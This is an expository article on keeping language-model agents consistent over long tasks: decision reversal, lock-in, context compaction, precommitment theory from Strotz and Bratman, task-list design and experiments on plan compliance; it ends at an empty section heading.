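# Persistent plans, task lists and commitment devices for language-model agents

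## Why agents undo their own work, and what commitment can do about it

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task through tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a search engine. The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, provides the tools, assembles the model's input and runs the actions it chooses. Such agents now write software and run experiments for hours at a stretch, during which they may repeat actions that have already succeeded, reverse their own edits and reopen settled questions. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count losing track of an earlier decision among the typical failures that single-step tests do not reveal. They say such an agent lacks coherence, which means keeping its actions consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and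 of the plan for reaching it. The remedies all hold the agent, with varying firmness, to something it decided earlier, so they all carry the risk that the decision was wrong.

### The agent loop

An agent works in rounds, or steps. The scaffold puts together an input from the user's request, some standing instructions and the history so far. The model reads this input and chooses an action, often after writing out some reasoning. The scaffold runs the action, adds the result to the history, and the next step begins. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the choice at step *t* as

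*a*ₜ ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the request, each *a* an action, each *o* the result that came back, and π the model together with its prompt. The sign ~ means that the action is a random draw, so the same input can lead to different actions. Nothing on the right-hand side stands for a decision. If the agent "decided" something at step 12, that decision exists at step 60 only as words in the history, or as traces in the files the agent has changed.

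An agent can also write a whole plan first and consult the model again only when a step fails. Otani and colleagues compared this with choosing one step at a time on multi-part questions answered using Wikipedia. Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of tasks when it chose step by step and in 5.9% when it planned ahead, but GPT-4.1-mini rarely repeated calls with either method.

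A model can read only a limited amount of text at each step (its context window). When the history nears that limit, the scaffold shortens or summarises it, a process called compaction. From then on, the scaffold sends the model only the shortened version. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model never sees the discarded material again in that session, and its later decisions can conflict with the original conversation.

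### A library chosen, dropped and chosen again

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to turn sales data into PDF reports. At step 5 the agent picks library A, the usual choice. A fails at step 12 because it cannot embed the Cyrillic font that some customers' names need. The agent tries two workarounds, then replaces A with library B, which produces correct reports. By step 60 the history no longer fits in the context window, so a summary replaces it. The summary contains the line "PDF export uses library B" but nothing about fonts. At step 64 the agent needs a table that runs over several pages, finds B's table functions clumsy, and notes that most projects use A. It removes B, rewrites the export code for A, and hits the same font error at step 75. Each choice was sensible given what the model could read at the time.

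*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a real case of this kind from an ordinary coding session. The agent, running on the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, had to stop a terminal program from copying stray line breaks along with selected text. It decided in its reasoning to intercept the program's copy function, but its context was compacted before it had written any of that code. Afterwards it concluded that this was impossible, built a workaround, and told the user so.

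The researchers froze the session just before the compaction and ran it forward again many times. With the harness's default summary, the agent kept to its original approach in 13 of 35 runs. With a compactor the researchers designed, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and lets it search the older history, it did so in 24 of 35. With no compaction, it did so in all 15 runs. In six of those 15, the agent raised the kind of objection that caused most of the failed runs, but each time it settled the objection in favour of the original plan because the answer was still in its history. After compaction, an agent could arrive at the same objection by reading the program's code, but it did not always find the answer again.

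The authors picked this single session because it had gone wrong, so the rates don't measure how often agents in general lose decisions. The comparison between the methods is stronger because every run started from the same moment and the scorers did not know which method had produced which run. On a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, a reduced version of the authors' compactor kept the direction in 14 of 20 runs, and the default summary kept it in none.

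### Four causes that look alike

At least four different causes can lead an agent to do A, then B, then A again. They look the same to someone who sees only the agent's actions, but a fix for one may not help with another.

An agent may reverse a decision because the reason for it is no longer in the input, as in the font example. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had strong models rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. The agents' progress survived because it was in files they could reread, whereas the rules were only in the conversation. A reason for leaving library A is usually only in the conversation too, and the usual summary prompts don't ensure that it is kept. For example, the prompt in OpenAI's Codex,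 reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), lists "key decisions made" among the things to include, but not the agent's reasons for them. One can check for this cause by looking for the reason in the input the model had when it reversed the decision. The remedy is to store the reason outside the conversation, in a plan or a decision log, and show it to the model again.

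Sometimes an agent can see the reason for its earlier choice and still wavers because the options are close. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses disagreement between runs on identical input as a measure of an agent's uncertainty. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that, in Korean-language decision scenarios, reverse a decision when given their own earlier output as input, which suggests that a record alone will not stop the wavering. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes the same problem in a robot at the mouth of two nearly equal corridors. The robot replans at every cycle and alternates its first move, although nothing around it has changed. It lacks hysteresis, a rule that it should switch only when the other option is better by some margin.

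If an agent repeatedly chose between A and B, picking A with probability *p* each time regardless of its earlier choices, two successive choices would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Over twenty choices, it would switch 9.5 times on average when *p* is 0.5 and 3.4 times when *p* is 0.9. Real agents can see their last choice, so their choices are not independent and they probably switch less. One can test for wavering by running the same input ten times. The remedy is to let the agent switch only when the other option is better by a set margin, or to add a rule against reopening the decision.

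The agent may also not know whether its action worked, because a server can finish a job and the confirmation can still get lost. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated such faults in a task where the agent had to set up a customer account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, 72% of runs contained a duplicated action, compared with 20% when the scaffold checked the actual state of the account before any retry. The prompt for the unchecked agent told it to retry without looking, so the 72% reflects a bad policy more than the model's own tendency. The drop still suggests that agents should check the actual state of things before repeating or undoing an action. In the library example, the agent might misread a warning during B's installation as a failure and go back to A. A decision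 log would not help, because it would preserve the false entry "B does not install".

Finally, the change may be right. For example, the user may mention that the reports must contain forms that customers can fill in, which B cannot make, or a new version of A may handle the font. No remedy should prevent this reversal. At most, the scaffold should have the agent record the new reason, so that it can start from there the next time the question comes up.

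### Needless reversal and lock-in

An agent makes a needless reversal when it undoes a sound decision without having learned anything relevant. Lock-in is the opposite error, in which an agent keeps a mistaken decision because the scaffold or the agent's own record discourages changing it.

Forbidding an agent to change its mind prevents needless reversals, but it also locks the agent into every mistaken decision. Suppose that an agent is about to change its mind *N* times during a task, that a share *g* of those changes is justified, that a needless reversal wastes *r* steps, and that being stuck with a mistake wastes *l* steps. A scaffold that allows every change wastes *r*(1 − *g*)*N* steps, and one that blocks every change wastes *lgN*. With twenty changes, five of them justified, and with *r* = 3 and *l* = 30, allowing every change wastes 45 steps and blocking every change wastes 150.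 With only one justified change, the figures are 57 and 30. These numbers are invented, but they show that a ban will look good on tasks where the agent's first decisions are nearly always right. A ban also prevents lucky escapes, in which an agent abandons a bad decision for no good reason. Only a rule that separates justified changes from the rest can reduce both needless reversals and lock-in.

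An agent can get locked into a bad choice even without a strict scaffold. Mehta and Datta (2026) observe in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* that a wrong early choice can steer every later tool call. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents navigate a graph of linked facts and forced their first move. Every method they tried failed when that move was attractive but wrong, and all did about equally well when it was correct. When the first move was not forced, agents that judged each step by its immediate appeal seldom recovered from an early mistake. So an agent can keep changing its mind about which library to use while sticking to a wrong reading of the task, and choosing afresh at every step prevents neither error.

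Written records can do the same damage. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied a widely used summariser and traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out a particular entry in the summary. Most of those entries were not supported by any tool result. The summariser had added them itself, and the agent could not tell them from established facts.

### Binding oneself, and sticking to a plan

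Economists and philosophers studied this problem in people long before language-model agents existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it as a series of choices that each seem to serve one's concerns but together serve them badly.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who plans how to use up a fixed stock over time and may revise the plan at any later date. At date τ the consumer values a plan *C* at

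Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(*t* − τ) · *u*[*C*(*t*), *t*] d*t*

where *u* is the satisfaction at time *t* and λ a weight that depends on how far off that time is. As τ moves forward the weights move with it, and yesterday's best plan may no longer be the best, even if everything has gone as expected. Take weights of 1 for today, 0.6 for tomorrow and 0.5 for the day after. On Monday, 10 units of satisfaction on Tuesday count as 6, and 15 units on Wednesday as 7.5, so the consumer plans to wait. On Tuesday the same two prospects count as 10 and 9, and the consumer does not wait. Strotz showed that plans stay consistent in general only if λ falls at a constant rate, λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ. Everyone else can either choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning, or bind their later selves, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. This he called precommitment.

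The agent that goes back to library A has lost a fact or drawn a different sample; the weights it gives to present and future have not shifted, as they do in Strotz. His device of binding still carries over, and so does his explanation of why people do not use it more, which is that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. Strotz thus described the worry about lock-in seventy years before it came up for agents.

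Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that people can sometimes keep to a plan without binding themselves in advance. A resolute chooser carries out an earlier plan because he adopted it. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) discusses McClennen's version of a well-known puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you truly intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you sick for a while. The money would arrive in the morning, so by the afternoon you would have no reason left to drink. Because you can foresee this at midnight, you cannot form the intention, and you get nothing. A resolute chooser would drink the toxin as planned, so he can form the intention and get the money.

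To many people, including Strotz himself, it seems irrational to follow a plan that is no longer the best merely because it once was. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had a harsher name for the same fault in ethics, "rule-worship". He meant following a rule that one accepts only for its good results, even when one can see that breaking it would have better results.

Bratman replies that reconsidering has drawbacks of its own. It takes time, and by then other plans depend on the decision. By step 64, for example, the tests and the installation script all assume library B. Reconsidering is therefore worthwhile only when the gain from switching outweighs the trouble of thinking the matter through again. People can rarely know this beforehand, so they rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run results. A person must reconsider on learning that the plan has become impossible, but need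 not on finding another reason for it. Other cases fall in between. When a theatre-goer finds that the tickets cost more than expected, a sound habit may well be to keep the plan without reconsidering. But if switching is obviously worth the trouble, the person should override the habit, unless they have special reason to distrust their own judgment. Bratman disagrees with McClennen on this point, and would not drink the toxin. Woolford and Suzuki interpret their coding session in this tradition's terms, as reconsideration without a new reason.

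Bratman ended by conjecturing that someone who designs a planner with limited resources can perhaps ignore Smart's complaint and build in whichever policy of reconsideration works best in the long run, even a resolute one. Such a planner simply runs its policy, but a language model can write an excellent argument for breaking a rule in its prompt and then break it. Whoever builds the scaffold must therefore decide what to leave to the model's interpretation and what to put into code.

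### Record, reminder and constraint

A record is stored text about what the agent decided and why. It gives the agent information without constraining what it does, and it is useless if the agent never consults it. In one of Woolford and Suzuki's comparisons, two groups of agents had the same tool for searching their older history. In the group whose compacted text explained what was missing and how to recover it, 8 of 37 searches concerned the design or earlier decisions. In the group without that explanation, none of 37 searches did.

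A reminder is text that the scaffold inserts when it is relevant, and the agent can ignore it. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) gives the wording of several. One, inserted after three identical calls in a row, advises the agent to examine the previous result and to make a different call "only when new evidence justifies it".

A constraint is code that blocks an action, such as a gate that keeps an agent from reopening finished work. It is the closest equivalent to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast.

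In the library example, the record would be a line in a file: "B, because A cannot embed the Cyrillic font." A reminder would put the same line in the agent's input when it tries to install A again. That may be enough if the agent has only lost track of why it chose B, but it may not be if the agent is wavering. In that case, the scaffold could reject any change to the project's list of libraries until the agent attaches a test in which A prints the font correctly. This check works even if the model keeps trying to switch to A. But it will also hold the agent to B when the user asks for forms that only A can make, unless whoever wrote the check allowed for that case.

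## Writing the plan down and keeping it in view

A persistent plan is the model's written account of what it will do. The scaffold stores this text outside the conversation and shows it to the model again at later steps. The plan is usually a task list in which each item is pending, in progress or completed.

### How a task list works

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, print the prompts and tool descriptions of a scaffold they built themselves. Its task list works like this:

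1. The system prompt instructs the model to begin any task of about three steps or more by calling a tool named update_plan. As long as there is no plan, the scaffold adds a reminder to make one before doing anything else.
2. The model passes the tool a list. Each item contains a short instruction, a status, and the same instruction in the form "Fixing the parser".
3. The scaffold keeps the list in memory. Before every later step it puts the current version at the end of the model's input, but not into the history, so old versions do not pile up there.
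4. When the model starts or finishes an item, it sends the list again with the new statuses. It should have exactly one item in progress, mark an item completed as soon as the work is done, and add items as it discovers them.

In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) explains why Manus, a general-purpose agent that Ji co-founded, used to keep its plan in a file called todo.md and tick off items as it went. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, and over that many calls the model tended to drift from its goals. Rewriting the file put the goals back at the end of the input, where a model is less likely to overlook them than in the middle of a long text.

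The other reason is price. Model providers charge less for the part of an input that matches the beginning of an earlier one, because they can reuse the computation, but changing one token removes the discount on everything after it. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet in 2025, an input of 100,000 tokens costs 3 cents with the discount and 30 cents without. If a scaffold kept the plan at the start of the input, every change to the plan would make the next input cost nearly the full price.

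Storing the plan where the agent can look it up may not be enough. Fan and colleagues gave agents a tool for fetching old results that the scaffold had cut from the history, and in 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no agent ever called it. An agent that has lost a piece of information often doesn't know that there is anything to look up.

### One list through three updates

For the sales reports in the library example, the agent writes a list of five items at step 1. The table shows that list and its state after three later updates, omitting the routine updates in between.

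| Item | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 18 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a PDF library | in progress | completed | completed (new wording) | completed |
| 2. Write the export code | pending | in progress | in progress | completed |
| 3. Write the tests | pending | pending | pending | completed |
| 4. Write the installation script | pending | pending | pending | completed |
| 5. Add the table that runs over several pages | pending | pending | pending | in progress |

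By step 6 the agent has picked library A, so it marks item 1 done and starts on the export code. A then fails on the Cyrillic font, so the agent switches to B. At step 18 it sends the list again with item 1 reworded: "Use PDF library B; A cannot embed the Cyrillic font." By step 58 only the long table remains. Compaction at step 60 removes the font error from the history, but the scaffold stores the list separately and shows it unchanged at step 61. When the agent finds B's table functions clumsy at step 64, the reason for rejecting A is still in its input.

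This works only because the agent reworded item 1. If it had left "Choose a PDF library", the list at step 64 would have shown that the choice was made and that item 5 was in progress, but not which library the agent chose or why. The agent could still have gone back to A. Fan and colleagues' instructions don't tell the agent to record reasons, and the list items have no field for them. A task list like this records progress, but it preserves a decision only if the agent happens to write it into an item.

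### Choices in building one

A prose plan has more room for reasons and conditions, such as "go back to A if the user needs forms". A list has statuses that code can read, so the scaffold can display progress or detect that the agent is about to stop with items pending. Giving each list item a free-text field combines the two. The task tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partly do this by letting the model read the whole list with one tool and a single task's full details with another.

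The plan can be stored in a file or in the scaffold's memory. Fan and colleagues keep it only in memory, so a new process would have to start without it. A file survives a restart, and the user can read and correct it. But its contents enter the model's context only when the model opens or rewrites the file, or when the scaffold inserts them. In Manus, the agent brought the plan back into its context by rewriting todo.md, which took an action each time.

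In an October 2025 talk, published as *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji said that in logs from the previous March or April, perhaps a third of all actions were spent updating the list in todo.md. Manus had since replaced the file with a separate planner agent, which the main agent calls like any other tool. Ji values the outside view this gives and notes that the planner can run on a different model. Schmid (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, adds that the planner returns a structured plan, which enters the input only when needed. He estimates that the old method wasted about 30% of tokens, whereas Ji's figure was for actions. Ji also said that todo.md still works and can give good results, so his objection was to how many actions it used. Neither reports whether agents drifted more or less after the change.

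Another choice is whether the model sends the whole list at every update or edits single items. Suppose a list has *n* items of *w* tokens each, and the agent sends it once at the start and again whenever it finishes an item. Sending the whole list each time takes

*n*(*n* + 1)*w*

tokens in total. If the agent instead writes each item once and then makes two small edits to it, of *u* tokens each, to start it and to complete it, the total is

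*nw* + 2*nu*.

If each item takes 30 tokens to write (*w*) and each edit takes 20 (*u*), rewriting a five-item list at every update takes 900 tokens in total and editing single items takes 350, a difference that hardly matters. For fifty items, the totals are 76,500 and 3,500. However, single edits need more tool calls, and if the model makes each call in a separate step, it has to reread its whole input each time.

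Sending the whole list also makes it easy to lose an item. If the model forgets to copy one, the scaffold can't distinguish this from a deliberate deletion. Claude Code used to work this way, with a tool called TodoWrite. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), a digest of the product's documentation, reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had replaced it with tools that create and update single tasks by number. It says the old method wasted tokens and risked losing data when several agents worked together. To remove a task with the new tools, the model must set its status to "deleted".

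Finally, the builder must decide what survives compaction. Fan and colleagues' scaffold keeps the system prompt and the user's original request word for word, and compaction doesn't affect the plan because it is kept outside the history. A model summarises the oldest part of the remaining history under fixed headings, including pending work and next steps. The agent then has two accounts of the outstanding work, one in the summary and one in the plan, and no code compares them. If the model had only written the plan in a reply, the summariser could shorten it or leave it out.

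### Does a task list help?

Fan and colleagues ran their scaffold with and without the task list. Switching it off removed the planning instructions, the reminders, the tool and the repeated display of the plan, but left everything else unchanged, including the loop detector. They tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5 at 128 billion. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task once, with a context window of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 300 steps.

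| Benchmark and model | Success without list | Success with list | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | | | | |
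| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

The smallest model solved nearly twice as many SWE-Bench tasks with the list, 126 instead of 68. This is the only statistically significant difference in success in the table. The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only tasks that one of the two versions solved and the other did not, and corrected for multiple comparisons. With the list, the 550B model solved ten fewer of the 500 SWE-Bench tasks, a loss of two points, and the differences on Terminal-Bench were at most four tasks out of 89. Still, the list never raised the success rate in the six comparisons for the three larger models, so if it affects their success at all, a small loss is more likely than a small gain.

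For the two strongest models, the benefit of the list was lower cost. On SWE-Bench, it cut the cost per task by about 30% for the 550B model and 32% for Mistral. On Terminal-Bench, it cut the cost by under 4% for the 550B model and about 40% for Mistral. The 120B model became more expensive on one benchmark and cheaper on the other. The researchers report no significance test for costs.

To explain these results, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what the agent was doing at each step, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators about 94% of the time. Without the list, half of the 30B model's SWE-Bench runs ended within five steps, and 68.6% ended before it had edited any source code. With the list, the median run lasted 40 steps, and 27.8% ended without an edit. The list apparently kept the model running long enough to attempt a repair, which also explains the higher cost.

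The 550B model and Mistral nearly always reached an edit, with or without the list, but with it they stopped sooner afterwards. The median SWE-Bench run fell from 108 steps to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly because the agents did less checking after their edits. Fan and colleagues call the checking they skipped redundant, and their analysis of failed runs supports this. The judge traced about 12 of the 550B model's failures to poor verification with the list and about 13 without it. For Mistral, the numbers were about 11 with the list and 9 without it. A list may help a strong model mainly by showing it when the task is finished.

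The 120B model fits neither pattern. With the list, it made no edits in 24.4% of its SWE-Bench runs, up from 15.6% without it. So we can't assume that a written plan keeps an agent going, and anyone adding a list to a scaffold should test it with the model they will use.

The study does not show that a list stops agents from undoing sound work, because it measures success and cost rather than reversals. Its closest measure is how often an agent re-edits a file, but such an edit may be an improvement as easily as a reversal. On SWE-Bench, the 550B model made 4.6 of these edits per task both with and without the list. With the list, Mistral's rate fell from 3.3 to 3.0 and the 120B model's from 3.5 to 2.8, while the 30B model's rose from 0.7 to 3.3, presumably because it now got as far as editing at all.

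The experiment was also not well suited to showing the effect of a persistent plan, which should matter most when compaction has removed earlier decisions from the input. Only 8.7% of SWE-Bench runs exceeded a 128,000-token window even when the scaffold did nothing to shorten the history, so most agents could still read their earlier decisions without a list. With a 32,000-token window the share was 78.7%, but Fan and colleagues did not switch planning off at that size.

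### Claude Code stops supplying the list by default

Anthropic has already removed the task list from Claude Code for its newer models. An August 14, 2026 entry in its changelog (Anthropic, 2026) records that Claude Code had stopped offering the task-tracking tools with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and all later models. The release notes give the version as 2.1.233. On September 10, Anthropic replaced this list of excluded models with a list of older models that still get the tools, ending with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. All other models go without them unless the user sets an option.

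The reason, according to Anthropic's documentation, is that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. The documentation advises developers to switch the tools back on only if their own application reads the calls, for example to show a progress display.

The changelog and the documentation give no figures for this. The decision is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that a list does not make stronger models more successful. It fits less well with their finding that the list made those models cheaper to run, although a list would save little checking for a model that already stops at the right moment.

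Keeping track of what to do next is also a different ability from remembering why an option was ruled out. In Woolford and Suzuki's coding session, GPT-6.1 Terra never kept to its original approach after the default summary. A model may know without a list that the long table comes next and still reinstall library A to make it. Anyone who removes the task list should therefore check whether the agent's decisions are recorded anywhere else that survives compaction.

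### False completions and stale items

In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, the model marks its own items "completed". The instructions ask it to do this when the work "is actually done", but no code checks the work. In the library example, the agent closed item 1 at step 6, before it had printed any Cyrillic names with library A. The error surfaced six steps later because the next item happened to use the font. If the test data had contained only Latin names, item 1 would have stayed marked as completed despite the mistake, and an agent that trusts its list has little reason to recheck finished items.

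Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OneDayAgent* that an agent can complete every subtask and still fail the original request, because over a long run it can lose track of early constraints or skip requirements that the user only implied. Their scaffold splits an everyday request, such as researching a topic and preparing slides on it, into at most six subtasks. At the end, it compares the result with the user's original words and repairs any gaps.

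They tested the two parts, splitting the request and checking the final result against it, separately on 104 tasks with the model GLM-5.2. With neither part, the agent scored 0.771 out of 1 and took 27.6 minutes on average. Splitting the request raised the score to 0.804 and the time to 38.1 minutes. The final check alone also gave 0.804 but took 29.7 minutes, adding only a fifth as much time. With both, the score was 0.821 and the time 53.6 minutes. Gaps this small on 104 tasks may be partly chance. The check also led to repairs more often when the agent had split the request, as one would expect if splitting makes it easier to lose a requirement, but the difference was only about nine tasks (8.6%) against four (3.9%).

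A list can also become outdated. Suppose the agent finishes the installation script but moves on without updating item 4. After compaction, its input may mention the script only as a pending item, so the agent writes the script again, perhaps over the working version. An item can also stop applying. If item 2 had read "Write the export code for library A" and the agent had not changed it at step 18, the scaffold would have kept telling it to use the wrong library at every step. A repeated stale item could do the same harm as the false summary entries that Min and Chen studied.

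The display that Fan and colleagues use includes a request to keep the plan up to date. The request is easy to add, but it leaves the updating to the model. A scaffold can do better where it can observe the facts itself. It could compare item 4 with the files on disk, or request a new list whenever the agent replaces a library. These checks can't determine whether the plan was good, and a scaffold that strictly enforces the list will also enforce its outdated items.

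## Deciding how strictly the agent must follow the plan

A scaffold can hold an agent to a plan more or less strictly. It can give the plan once, as advice. It can repeat the plan at later steps as a reminder, which is what displaying a task list does. Or it can reject any action that the plan doesn't allow.

Suppose the scaffold in the library example had restricted the agent to the plan it had at step 6, which still named A. When the font error at step 12 gave the agent an excellent reason to switch to B, the scaffold would have blocked the installation. Such a scaffold can detect that an action departs from the plan, but not whether the departure is a good idea. How strict it should be therefore depends on how often agents depart from their plans and how often they are right to do so.

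### A score for following the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. Its system prompt advises the model to work in four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the program.
4. Validation: run that test, and write more tests to check the repair.

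SWE-agent does not enforce this plan. In most of the runs, one of four models attempted one of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified under one of eight settings. The first five were the standard plan, no plan, the plan without reproduction, the plan without validation, and the plan with the patch moved before reproduction. Two more added a phase to the standard plan, either running the project's existing tests at the start and the end or summarising the changes before submission. In the eighth, the scaffold repeated the standard plan every five steps.

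To score a run, the researchers sort its actions into phases and compute three fractions. For a plan with *m* phases,

coverage = (plan phases that occur in the run) / *m*

order = (largest number of plan phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order) / *m*

fidelity = *m* / (*m* + phases in the run that are not in the plan)

The compliance score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, ∛(coverage × order × fidelity), so a high value on one cannot fully make up for a low value on another.

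Suppose an agent writes a failing test, reads the code, edits it, runs the project's existing tests and submits. It has covered three of the four phases, so coverage is 0.75. It wrote the test before reading the code, so at most two phases are in the planned order (navigation and patch, for instance), and order is 0.5. Running the existing tests is a fifth phase outside the plan, so fidelity is 4/5, or 0.8. The score is ∛(0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8), about 0.67.

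A missing phase lowers both coverage and order, so omissions reduce the score much more than detours do. Liu and colleagues describe one run that went straight from reading to patching, which works out to 0.63, and another that completed every phase but wrote its test before reading the code, which works out to 0.91. Both runs failed. In the second, the agent had to keep changing a test it had written too early.

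### Compliance and success

With the standard plan, the four models had these success rates and average scores:

| Model | Issues solved | Score of solved runs | Score of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small followed the plan almost perfectly. It lost points mainly on fidelity, because it also ran the projects' existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider good practice. Solved runs were significantly more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small (*p* = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (*p* = 0.032), but for DeepSeek-V3 the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.60).

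GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its solved ones, though this too may be chance (*p* = 0.285). The researchers attribute the difference to the model adapting to the problem. When the issue description shows where the bug is, the model often skips reproduction and goes straight to the patch. On harder issues it follows the plan more closely and also fails more often. If they are right, the difficulty of the issue explains both the compliance and the failures, and compliance itself does no harm.

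The figures for each difficulty level only partly support this explanation. Failed runs still followed the plan more closely than solved runs on easy issues (0.81 against 0.75) and medium ones (0.78 against 0.74), and the explanation holds there only if some issues labelled easy were hard for this model. On hard issues, solved runs followed the plan more closely (0.83 against 0.68). Skipping a phase may be harmless only when the bug is obvious.

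Since difficulty affects both compliance and success, the experiments that changed the plan are better evidence of what a plan does.

### Why an incomplete plan can be worse than none

All four models solved fewer issues without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they followed much of the same procedure unprompted, although GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the issue. The drop was larger for the two DeepSeek models, and largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though neither had followed the plan closely when given it. Without the plan, they mostly went from reading to patching, then stopped.

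The plan also did some damage. The number of issues solved only without it was 16 for Devstral-small, 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 for each of the other two models. These counts include only issues whose outcome stayed the same across three runs with the standard plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a wrong test, and then repeatedly revised its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have remembered some of these correct patches from their training data. Even so, this is a clear example of lock-in, caused by a few lines of advice that the agent was free to ignore.

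Overall, leaving out one phase did more harm than leaving out the plan, most likely because the agents took the plan to be complete. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that lacked only that phase. Without a plan, a model keeps the habits it acquired in training, but an incomplete plan suppresses some of them without replacing them. The harm was greatest where a model depended on the missing phase. Leaving out validation did serious harm to the results of GPT-5 mini, which uses it to catch and revise wrong patches, but had little effect on those of DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation anyway.

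DeepSeek-R1 makes the result look stronger than it is. When the plan omitted the reproduction phase, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 cases, and many of those runs ended early. But it did the same in 413 cases when the plan only gained a summary at the end, a change that barely affected the other three models. These failures probably reflect sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and tell us little about incomplete plans.

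The finding suggests checking a task list that the agent wrote itself for omissions before displaying it at every step. In the library example, a list without the item "Write the tests" might be worse than no list, because the agent would have a reason to think it had finished.

Adding phases to the plan helped little. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran the existing tests, and the small drops in their results when told to do so are probably chance. DeepSeek-V3's results dropped more, apparently because the long test output at the start led it to repair the test environment instead of looking for the bug. When the plan put the patch first, Devstral-small still wrote its test first. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan and solved 196 issues, up from 191, but the gain disappeared among issues with stable outcomes. So a model may override advice that conflicts with its habits, which protects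 it from a bad plan but also makes a good, unfamiliar plan less useful.

### What a reminder adds

Liu and colleagues report that repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised success, and that the improvement held among issues with stable outcomes. They tried this because the original plan competes with a growing history of file contents and error messages.

However, most compliance scores changed surprisingly little. DeepSeek-V3's rose by 0.02 for both solved and failed runs, GPT-5 mini's did not change, and Devstral-small's changed by at most 0.01. If the reminder helped these models, it probably didn't do so by getting them to complete more phases. It may have helped by repeating the goal at the end of the input, which is how Ji thought Manus's todo.md worked. The score for DeepSeek-R1's failed runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42, about as low as in the setting with the added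 summary, where the model had often written malformed calls. A reminder is easy to add, but it changes the prompt, which may make a fragile model perform worse.

The researchers also tried 31 issues from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, choosing ones that at least one of the models could solve. Average compliance across all settings was 13% lower on these issues. The agents spent most of their effort on reading and patching, and often never reached validation. The researchers recommend treating compliance as a signal rather than something to maximise. A scaffold could detect harmful departures from the plan, such as submitting a patch without having tested it, and send the reminder then.

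### Plans that agents write and then abandon

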